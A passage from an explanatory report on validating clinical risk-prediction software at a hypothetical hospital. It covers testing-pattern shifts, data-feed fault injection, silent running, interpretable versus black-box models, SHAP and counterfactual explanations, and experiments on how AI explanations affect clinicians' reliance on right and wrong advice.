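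To check for this, a developer needs two groups of patients whom staff tested differently. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) used weekday and weekend patients. They define clinical presence as the process that determines when staff see a patient and what they record, and a clinical presence shift as a change in that process. Their data covered 31,692 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, where weekend patients who went on to do well had fewer tests than similar weekday patients.

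The researchers trained one version of each model on weekday admissions and another on an equal number of weekend admissions, then tested both on the same weekend patients. The difference between the two results shows how much worse a model performs after training on the weekday pattern. On a scale much like the AUROC, the difference was 0.016 for a model that ignored the timing and absence of tests. It was 0.011 both for a model that used this information as inputs and for the researchers' own model, which also learned to predict when the next tests would happen.

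Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that their model handles the shift better, but the evidence is weak. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 0.01, and their model did no better overall than the simpler one with the same inputs. Developers often leave out information about testing patterns in the hope that the model will transfer better to other settings. The results cast doubt on that assumption, because leaving the information out brought no visible advantage here.

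Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, found that information about when and how often staff take measurements can improve predictions at the hospital where a model was trained without clearly improving them elsewhere. Pike trained models on 7,762 patients from one Boston hospital to predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours in intensive care. Some models used only patients' measurements and how they changed over time, while others also used the timing and frequency of the measurements. On later patients at the same hospital, adding this information raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876. On patients at 204 other hospitals, it made no clear difference (0.819 without it and 0.818 with it).

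The timing information did help when Pike trained the models on many hospitals, and the benefit carried over to the Boston patients. Training on varied practices may therefore matter more than training on many patients, although the datasets also differed in other ways. The invented hospital has reason to ask the vendor how many hospitals supplied the training data and whether anyone has tested the model at a hospital with different practices.

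The hospital probably can't retrain the vendor's model, but it can compare the model's results on weekdays and weekends, or before and after the hospital changes its rules for ordering tests. The model passes if sensitivity and calibration stay within the committee's limits in both periods. If it fails, the vendor can retrain or recalibrate it on data with the new pattern. In Pike's tests, retraining on records with half or three quarters of the measurements removed restored the advantage of the timing information, but made predictions worse for patients with complete records. A hospital whose data feeds fail only occasionally would therefore do better with a separate fallback than with a model retrained on incomplete records.

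### Inject realistic faults

A wrong value can be worse than a missing one, because the software has no gap to detect. The analyst can copy a set of past records, introduce one fault at a time and see whether the software catches it:

| Fault | How to imitate it | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong units | Send one laboratory's lactate results in a different unit | Convert the value or reject it |
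| Late results | Hold back every result for two, four and eight hours | Show how old the last value is, and stop using it after a set time |
| Duplicated records | Enter each result twice | Give the same score as before |
| Dead data feed | Remove everything from one source for the last 12 hours | Withhold the score and notify technical staff |

One of the first tests should be whether the software handles units correctly. Laboratories report lactate in millimoles per liter or milligrams per deciliter, and 1 millimole per liter equals about 9 milligrams per deciliter. Suppose the invented hospital's model expects milligrams, and a very sick patient has a lactate of 6 millimoles per liter and a breathing rate of 24. With the two-input formula from the previous section, the correct risk is 54%. If the software reads the 6 as milligrams, the calculated risk falls to 5% and no alert appears.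 A check for impossible values wouldn't catch the error, because 6 milligrams per deciliter is a normal result, so the software has to read the unit that comes with the number.

A late result can have a similar effect. Suppose this patient's lactate was 1.5 millimoles per liter in the morning and is now 4.0, so the risk should be 27%. Until the new result arrives, software that carries the old one forward will show 7%.

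Duplicate results most distort the predictions of models that count tests. Staff often test patients more frequently when they are worried about them, so a model may have learned to predict a higher risk for patients with many results. If a faulty interface sends every result twice, patients who are well may start to set off alerts.

Pike simulated a failed data feed by deleting the final 12 hours of measurements. The error measure was log loss, which is lower for better predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones most heavily. With complete records from many hospitals, models that used timing information had a log loss 0.004 lower than models that didn't, but after the deletion it was 0.018 higher. Recalibrating on records with the same gap reduced this disadvantage only to 0.008.

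During an outage, the safest response is usually to stop showing the score. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) advise developers to define fixed fallbacks for missing data and suggest that a system could also decline to predict when its uncertainty is too high.

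A model's own estimate of its uncertainty may be a poor guide when data are missing. Subramanian (2026), in *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, trained models to forecast the forces under people's feet as they walked, then hid half of each recording. One model's error more than tripled, from 0.179 to 0.608. Subramanian measured uncertainty by running the model several times with random parts switched off and recording how much the forecasts varied. This variation should have increased when the readings were hidden, but it fell by more than half. The software had replaced the hidden readings with averages, which probably made every recording look typical.

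Walking data are very different from hospital records, and this was only one way of estimating uncertainty. But many clinical models also fill gaps with averages, so a fixed rule is safer. The invented hospital could require the software to withhold a patient's score if no vital signs have been recorded for 12 hours, or if no laboratory results have arrived for any patient for two hours. The screen should then show that the score is unavailable and direct staff to use the National Early Warning Score, because a nurse could mistake a blank space for a low risk.

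### Run the model silently and compare the results

In silent running, the software scores current patients but nobody caring for them sees the output. Researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did this with a model that predicted how long children with heart conditions would stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model scored 1,052 admissions over six months. The predictions were stored out of clinicians' sight and couldn't influence their decisions, so the researchers could compare the predictions with what happened under normal care.

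Performance often drops at this stage. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that detects side effects of cancer treatment in clinical notes. Over three months and 884 notes, it performed worse than in tests on older notes, which its developers attribute to changes in documentation and in the mix of patients. A faulty data connection can cause the same kind of drop. A hospital needs to know the cause because it can repair a faulty connection but can't change its mix of patients.

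Ötles and colleagues found a way to separate the two. Their model gave each adult inpatient at Michigan a daily risk of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that patients often catch in hospital. It was a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs. The researchers first tested it on a year of past data from a research warehouse, a database that receives a processed copy of the hospital's records a day to a week later. They then ran it silently for a year on a live feed. Finally, they extracted the records of those same live patients from the warehouse and scored them again:

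| Patients | Source of data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to June 2020 | Warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |

The first and third rows use the same data source, so the difference between them reflects changes in patients and care. The second and third rows cover the same patients, so they differ only in how the data reached the model. The total drop in AUROC splits accordingly:

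0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011.

The new patients were slightly easier to rank, even though the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital considerably, so the live data feed accounted for the whole loss in ranking performance. That loss was small, and with only 188 infections in the live year it could be due to chance. By contrast, the Brier score, for which lower is better, worsened by 0.023 between the years and by only 0.003 because of the live feed. Both years' scores were far worse than the 0.007 that a model would get by giving every patient the average risk, so the output was useful for ranking patients but not as a probability.

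To find the cause of the problem, the researchers replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version. Halfway through the year, correcting the patients' medication history raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, the largest gain from any group. They also found that the two systems had processed the same location codes differently, which a hospital can fix by using the same processing code in both. Entries that staff later revise are harder to fix. Doctors often cancel or change drug orders, so the team switched to records of the drugs nurses had given, which arrive later but seldom change.

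On 10 of the 356 days, a fault in the feed of admissions and transfers stopped the model from producing scores. For 46 hospital stays, the highest score from live data differed from the highest score from warehouse data by at least 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, and 41 of those stays included many days when the model had failed to run. The 46 stays were only 0.2% of the total, too few to affect the AUROC much, but an error that large could determine whether a patient gets any attention.

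The invented hospital should repeat this comparison with its own model. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends measuring discrimination, calibration, net benefit, the number of alerts and subgroup results during a silent run. The hospital should include patients with missing inputs as a subgroup. The model passes if its live results, both overall and in that subgroup, stay within the limits the committee set for the earlier tests. If it fails, the hospital should keep the scores hidden while it looks for the cause, and restart the run after any repair that changes them.

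How long this takes depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*. About 42 patients a month deteriorate at the invented hospital, so collecting 100 cases would take under two and a half months. If 30% of patients lack a lactate result, collecting 100 cases among them would take eight months. The committee could run the model for three months and rely on the deletion test for patients without a lactate result, as long as the live results agree with it.

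During the run, the software should save a copy of the inputs used for each score. Staff will later overwrite some of those entries with corrections, and without the copy an analyst could not tell whether a patient was missed because of a flaw in the model or because of the data it received.

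## Why black-box outputs are rejected, and what explanations can supply

A nurse at the invented hospital can't tell from a percentage alone whether an alert is false. Many software makers now add an explanation to the score. Some researchers consider these explanations misleading and want simpler models instead, while others would put the effort into better testing.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model a black box if its owner keeps the calculation secret or if the calculation is too complicated for anyone to follow. Epic's first sepsis model would become much clearer if the company published its weights, but the second version would be hard to follow even if Epic published all of it.

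### What clinicians object to

Most of the evidence on clinicians' objections comes from interviews. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies in which clinicians used or tried machine-learning tools. Only eight involved tools already in routine use.

One objection to black-box outputs is that clinicians can't spot errors. A member of a rapid response team in the review gave the example of a temperature wrongly entered as 20. The software raises an alarm, and someone has to check on the patient anyway, which the clinician said "defeats the purpose". If the screen had listed the temperature as the reason for the alarm, the mistake would have been obvious. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, written by infectious disease specialists, also complains that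 opacity makes it hard to check whether a prediction is plausible.

Clinicians also struggle to weigh an unexplained score against what they already know. An intensive care doctor in the review said that a bedside visit would yield one or two pieces of information that were better than what the algorithm had. But a doctor who notices that a patient is breathing fast can't tell whether the score already includes that sign, and so may count it twice. Rudin describes a similar problem in American courts. COMPAS, a secret formula that estimates a defendant's risk of being arrested again, doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to account for that themselves, and many may not know that it's missing from the score.

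Accountability comes up less often in the interviews. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. One junior doctor worried that scores would become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust a printed number more than a colleague's intuition. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers for *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. One paper includes the argument that a doctor sued after following an unexplained output could not show that following it was reasonable. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a court would look at the doctor's whole decision process, including more than the score.

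Some clinicians want to be able to explain a model's prediction to the patient. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed explanations from a prototype to 12 German cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist. The prototype predicts decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. Four of the 15 thought that a chart of the model's reasons would help them talk to patients, and two objected to using it that way. One cardiologist, commenting on a table of numbers, said that patients mainly want to know whether they will get better or worse.

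The most practical complaint is that staff can't tell from a score what to do next. An emergency doctor in the review by Parsons and colleagues gave this as the reason "most of us ignore" a sepsis score. An anesthetist testing a different tool asked what the patient's blood pressure should be to lower the risk. Across the studies, clinicians cared most about factors they could change and had little use for those they couldn't, like age. Some insisted that the factors be causes of the outcome and not just associated with it.

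Only one tool in the review came without any explanation. It recommended doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, and the 13 critical care pharmacists who tested it seldom followed its advice. The review attributes this to the tool being a black box, but that can't be the only reason. The review also lists this study among those where clinicians preferred their own way of managing patients, and notes that some recommended doses did not match what was available.

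Some people will accept an unexplained score. Six of the 14 Australians gave more weight to accurate predictions than to accurate explanations, and a senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if its explanation was poor. Another nurse saw less need for an explanation when software assigns a bed than when it helps tell pneumonia from another lung disease.

Some of what clinicians want is information about how a model was developed, rather than an explanation of individual scores. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) reports interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI specialists. The clinicians wanted to know where the training data came from, how many patients they covered and whom the developers had left out, so that they could judge whether the model suited a particular patient. A vendor can supply this in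 writing, and American model cards contained much of it.

### Models simple enough to read

One remedy is to use a model that clinicians can read. Rudin defines an interpretable model as one whose form the developer has restricted to make it useful to people or consistent with what they know about the subject. A developer might limit the model to a few inputs, or require the predicted risk to rise whenever lactate rises. Another option is an additive model, which adds up one curve for each input, so a doctor can look at each curve separately.

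The best-known medical argument for such models comes from a project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment reduced their risk of death. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care could have withheld that treatment. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

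Ordinary validation would probably have missed this problem. Patients with asthma in the test data had received the same extra care, so they too would have died less often, and the model would have looked well calibrated even in a plot of asthma patients alone. A doctor who saw "asthma: minus 1 point" on a score sheet would have objected at once.

The philosopher Alex John London, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, disputes that the model was biased. It estimated the risk of death under the care patients normally received, and for that purpose the low figure was correct. London argues that with better data on treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He is right about the source of the error, but someone first has to notice that the score doesn't measure the need for treatment, and they are much more likely to notice if the weight is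 visible.

Doctors have designed readable scores by hand for decades, and the National Early Warning Score is one of them. Rudin wants software to produce scores that look just as simple but are as accurate as any other model. One method searches for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model,

where the size might be the number of rules and λ is the price of adding one. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. The number of possible rule lists is enormous, so the search needs clever shortcuts. A program called CORELS found the best list for one set of Florida court data in under a minute. The list had three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offenses, and its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

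A short list of inputs also reduces the chance of typing errors. If staff enter 130 items by hand and get 1% of them wrong, 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

Readable models take more work to build, and many organizations have no analyst trained to build them. Vendors also have a commercial reason to avoid them, since a company can hardly charge per prediction for a formula that a hospital could copy onto a card.

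### Explaining a prediction after the fact

The other remedy is post hoc explanation, in which a separate method describes the output of a model that remains a black box. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, a summary of a paper by Boris Babic and colleagues, stresses that the black box still makes the prediction and that the readable function only approximates the black box.

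Feature attribution methods divide a prediction among the model's inputs. A common one for models that use tables of patient data is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). It starts from a baseline, the model's average output for a reference group of patients, and gives each input a positive or negative contribution to the difference between that baseline and the patient's score.

Suppose the baseline at the invented hospital corresponds to a risk of 5%. SHAP often works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and for 5% this is ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94. For one patient the contributions are:

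| Input | Contribution | Log-odds so far | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.94 | 5% |
| Breathing rate | +1.2 | −1.74 | 15% |
| Lactate | +0.9 | −0.84 | 30% |
| Age | +0.3 | −0.54 | 37% |
| Normal blood pressure | −0.2 | −0.74 | 32% |

The final risk is 1/(1 + e^0.74), or 32%. The contributions add up in log-odds but not in percentage points. In the table, lactate raises the risk from 15% to 30%, but if lactate were added first, it would raise the risk only from 5% to 11.5%.

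If a model adds up weighted inputs, each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. The two-input formula in the section on missing data had weights of 0.6 for lactate and 0.12 for breathing rate. A lactate 1.5 millimoles per liter above average would contribute 0.9, and a breathing rate 10 breaths per minute above average would contribute 1.2.

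In a tree-based model, the effect of one input can depend on another. Suppose a model adds 1.0 to the log-odds only if a patient has both fast breathing and high lactate. If the SHAP calculation adds breathing first, it assigns the full 1.0 to lactate, and if it adds lactate first, it assigns the full 1.0 to breathing. SHAP averages over every possible order, so each input receives 0.5. A doctor who saw those two figures couldn't tell that high lactate alone would have changed nothing.

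An attribution still helps clinicians check the score. The nurse can count the patient's breaths again and look up when the lactate sample was taken. If the largest contribution came from an order for antibiotics, the doctor would know that the score mostly reflected their own suspicion, as happened with Epic's first sepsis model. But the attribution doesn't show whether 32% is the right risk, because a badly calibrated model would produce the same kind of table.

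The table also contains no information about causes. Breathing rate contributes 1.2 because patients in the training data who breathed fast deteriorated more often, and fast breathing is often the body's response to an illness. If the model adds up its inputs, a sedative that slowed this patient's breathing to the average would cut the displayed risk from 32% to 13%, but it could kill the patient. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* gives the same warning about SHAP and a related method, LIME. An attribution therefore can't supply the blood pressure target the anesthetist wanted. Setting one requires evidence about what happens when doctors change a patient's blood pressure.

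Counterfactual explanations seem to come closer to an answer. They describe a small change in the inputs that would have led to a different output. For this patient, an average breathing rate alone would still leave the predicted risk above the hospital's 10% threshold. Adding an average lactate would bring it down to 5.5%, and a doctor could easily mistake that for a treatment plan.

The German heart specialists saw this danger. One pointed out that a counterfactual might lead someone to give a blood transfusion just to raise the hemoglobin level, and that one suggested sodium level was incompatible with life. Six of the 15 at first misread three alternative scenarios as one patient's results over time.

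For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which colors the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. A radiologist can use such a map to notice that a model relied on the wrong part of an X-ray, but not to learn how the model used the parts it relied on.

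A language model can also turn an attribution into a sentence, such as "The risk is high because the patient is breathing fast and has a raised lactate." A busy nurse will find that easier to read than a chart, but the word "because" suggests a causal link that the attribution doesn't support. The language model may also add a plausible reason that had no part in the calculation. This is more likely if it receives only the patient's record and the score, since neither shows how the score was calculated. A hospital should at least require the software to check that every factor in the text appears in the attribution and changes the risk in the direction the text states.

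### What clinicians made of the explanations

Haas and colleagues gave each participant three explanations of the same prediction. Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first. Two preferred a short rule based on two laboratory values, from a method called Anchors, but ten found the rule too simple to be of much use. Eight wanted a combination, for instance a SHAP chart by default with counterfactuals available at a click.

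These are opinions about one example, from a model trained on only 118 patients. They may also partly reflect agreement with the SHAP chart, because ten participants said it matched their own experience. A chart that confirms what a cardiologist already believes is reassuring, but the cardiologist learns little from it. Evans, Bryant and colleagues also warn, in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, that practitioners may trust a wrong prediction if its explanation seems satisfactory.

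Explanations were more useful when they drew attention to something a clinician had overlooked. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, watched five psychologists at a Danish online clinic use a model that suggests which of four conditions to treat. One invented patient had a fear of heights but low scores on all the usual questionnaires. The model suggested treatment for a specific phobia, and the explanation attributed this mainly to one answer, in which the patient reported having a phobia. "Oh, didn't see that," one psychologist said. The explanation required no causal knowledge because it only had to point to the relevant answer in the record.

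Different explanation methods can also give different reasons for the same prediction. Rahman and colleagues showed participants an alert with explanations from two methods. One method's main factor matched the vital sign that had set off the hospital's existing alarm, but none of the other's factors did. Participants were not very concerned as long as the prediction was right, and some noted that doctors often reach the same conclusion from different evidence. But the researchers had chosen only correct predictions, so participants never had to use an explanation to catch a mistake, which is when a wrong explanation would do the most harm.

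### Should explanation be a requirement?

Rudin's main argument against post hoc explanations is that a readable explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the model for 90% of patients, a doctor gets a wrong explanation for one in ten and can't tell which.

This argument is strongest against methods that approximate the whole model with a simpler one. SHAP contributions add up to the model's own output by design, so they don't fail in that way. But they can still leave out how the model combined its inputs, as in the example of breathing and lactate. Rudin also criticizes explanations for omitting too much.

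An approximation of a black-box model can produce similar outputs while using different inputs from the original. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal history are both correlated with race.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, accepts that post hoc explanations are approximations but argues that they can still give users a working understanding of a black box, make clinicians and software more accurate as a team, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Blackman and Veerapen add that all medical science simplifies and that nobody dismisses it for that reason.

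Other critics doubt that medicine needs explanations. London points out that doctors often rely on treatments whose workings nobody fully understands, and that convincing theories have misled them. For example, surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible in breast cancer because they had a plausible theory of why this would prevent recurrence, but trials later proved the theory wrong. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that present methods are unlikely to bring trust, transparency or protection against bias to decisions about individual patients, and recommends thorough validation instead.

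One objection to relying on validation alone is that it doesn't transfer well from one hospital to another. A drug that works in a trial usually works in other cities, but an authority quoted by Blackman and Veerapen describes a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development and then had problems in Thailand, where poor lighting made many of the photographs unusable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this is a reason to examine the training data, and that a model with explanations can also fail in a new place.

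The case for testing a model is stronger than the case for explaining its outputs. Epic's first sepsis model missed most of the patients with sepsis at Michigan, and explanations attached to its alerts could not have revealed this, because the missed patients had no alerts. But in the asthma case, a doctor reading the model could have found an error that testing on past patients would have missed. Because the two checks find different faults, a hospital that can do both has good reason to.

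Much then depends on whether readable models are less accurate. Blackman and Veerapen argue that requiring readability can never improve the best achievable accuracy, because readable models are a subset of all models. That is true, but the loss in accuracy could be zero, and a hospital chooses between particular models, which may not be the best possible of either kind.

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful variables, where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In Rudin's work on power grid failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Understanding the models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions significantly. Haas and colleagues also cite research in which additive models were competitive with black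 boxes.

But there are counterexamples, including the neural network for pneumonia. The Danish comparison with the National Early Warning Score is inconclusive on this point, because the complex model also used laboratory results and medical history.

Rudin suggests a rule banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says the burden of proof falls on whoever deploys the black box, and predicts that such a rule would almost end the use of black boxes for these decisions. The rule would be hard to apply, since it is difficult to prove that no good readable model exists.

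Rudin's weaker proposal is more practical. It would require anyone who introduces a black box to also report how well readable models performed. The invented hospital could ask its vendor for these results now. If a readable model found 295 of the 500 deteriorating patients instead of 300, with the same number of false alerts, its net benefit would be 0.0005 lower. The committee could then decide whether having a model that staff can check is worth missing five more patients a year.

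The law doesn't settle the question either. Supporters of requiring explanations often cite the EU's data protection regulation, but critics reply that it explicitly mentions a right to an explanation only in a non-binding recital. Rudin adds that it is unclear whether such an explanation would have to be accurate. In the United States, the FDA's criterion on independent review concerns whether software falls outside device regulation and doesn't ban black boxes.

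Blackman and Veerapen conclude that explanations are unnecessary as long as a clinician makes the decision, though they oppose black boxes that act on their own. Their conclusion relies on the clinician being able to overrule a bad score. They cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, even with explanations. Only experiments can show whether a particular explanation helps.

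## Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

A good explanation should make clinicians more likely to follow a model when it is right and to overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers test this by giving clinicians a set of cases, including some the model gets wrong, and comparing those who see an explanation with those who see only the model's answer. They have to report results for right and wrong advice separately, because if a model is right 80% of the time, an explanation that leads everyone to agree with it will raise average accuracy while worsening automation bias.

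### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known early experiment in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used case descriptions and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had respiratory failure. Without help, they were right about 73% of the time. They then saw a model's assessment of whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and half also saw a saliency map, or heat map, of the X-ray.

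A reasonably accurate model raised participants' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with a heat map. The researchers also used models trained to be biased. One gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, so participants could have seen that something was wrong. The biased models still lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without a heat map. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) gives the drop with a heat map as 9.1 points, so the heat maps recovered little of the loss.

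This calls into question the FDA's criterion on independent review, which assumes that clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation can judge it. But clinicians might have found a sentence such as "high risk because the patient is over 80" easier to reject than a heat map, and later experiments have tested explanations in words.

### Explanations that strengthen right and wrong advice alike

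In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested how written reasons for an AI's advice affected the diagnoses of 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student worked through 15 cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. In each case, the student divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The advice was right in about 73% of cases. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw clinical reasons for it. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of points on the correct diagnosis and paid students more for higher accuracy.

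The abstract reports that explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The main results table in the paper shows somewhat larger effects:

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

Because the advice was usually right, explanations still raised average accuracy by about three points.

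Wrong advice did the most damage to students who had been right at first. They had put about 80 points on the correct diagnosis, but after seeing wrong advice they put 36 on it, and only 21 if the advice came with reasons.

Some movement was reasonable, since the AI was a fairly good adviser. Suppose a student gives the correct diagnosis 80 points and the other four 5 points each, and knows that the AI is right 73% of the time. If the AI's errors are spread evenly, it names any particular wrong diagnosis with probability 0.27/4, or 0.0675. When it names a wrong one, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the correct diagnosis

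0.80 × 0.0675 / (0.05 × 0.73 + 0.95 × 0.0675) = 0.54.

The student should have kept about 54 points on the correct diagnosis. Students gave up too many points even without an explanation, and they gave up more with one.

Khanna and colleagues also worked backwards from each student's change of mind to the AI accuracy that would justify it. When the advice was right, students behaved as if the AI were 84% accurate when they saw no explanation and 88% accurate when they saw one. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 76% and 79%. Explanations therefore raised students' trust in the AI by about the same amount in both cases, and hardly improved their ability to tell good advice from bad.

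Laypeople showed the same pattern more strongly in Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a study that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In its first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Participants' accuracy changed as follows:

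| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each explanation format that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if the explanations mainly made the AI more persuasive.

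### Text, heat maps and lists of diagnoses

An explanation's format can also affect how well clinicians reject wrong advice. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays. The researchers wanted people who were trained to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with an added heat map, 20 with an added written explanation and 20 with both additions.

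Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. But when the AI was wrong, participants did 6.2 points worse with only text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points worse than with both. They still liked text best, and thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had made the two models equally accurate.

Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how factually correct each explanation was. An explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still support a wrong suggestion from the AI. When this happened, participants who saw text explanations were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than those who saw no explanation. True statements are therefore not enough reason for a hospital to approve an explanation.

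*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for written explanations. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with a comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

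Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the AI's mistakes, but their figures on wrong advice only partly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, whether it came with step-by-step reasoning or almost no explanation. When the AI gave a list of diagnoses and the first was wrong, they followed it in 63% to 80% of cases.

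The AI's accuracy also differed between formats. It was 80% with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with the plain diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list, so some radiologists received better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the researchers found no significant benefit when they kept only cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this excludes the cases where the AI's help made the largest difference. The experiment shows that step-by-step advice can work better overall, but it is weak evidence that reading the reasoning made radiologists better at judging the advice.

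Another possible remedy is to show the AI's uncertainty. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, some students saw a single diagnosis and others saw probabilities for several. When the advice was wrong and came without an explanation, students who saw probabilities were more cautious, keeping 18% of their points on the correct diagnosis, compared with 10% for those who saw a single diagnosis. Adding an explanation made students less cautious, reducing these figures to 12% and 7%.

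### Whether expertise protects clinicians

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of typing their own diagnosis for each of 12 skin photographs. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Its wrong advice had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it, which the researchers attribute to medical training. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe also reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

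However, the doctors' unaided accuracy was only 11.5%, so wrong advice could hardly lower it. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without any change in accuracy. Data on how often the doctors switched to the AI's answer would be needed to tell whether they resisted wrong advice.

Xu and colleagues also compared the doctors with 320 medical students on the same task and found more "deferential" participants among the students, meaning people who were right only on cases where the AI was right. But each participant saw just two or three cases with wrong advice. A doctor with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would get all of those cases wrong about three times in four, and could easily be counted as deferential. Students who knew less dermatology would get them all wrong even more often. The result is consistent with expertise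 protecting against deference, but differences in knowledge alone could explain it.

The explanations did not clearly help the doctors either. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a language-model explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors who saw the explanations were better at judging when they were right. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) presents this as a possible benefit, and it could be one if less confident doctors ask for a second opinion.

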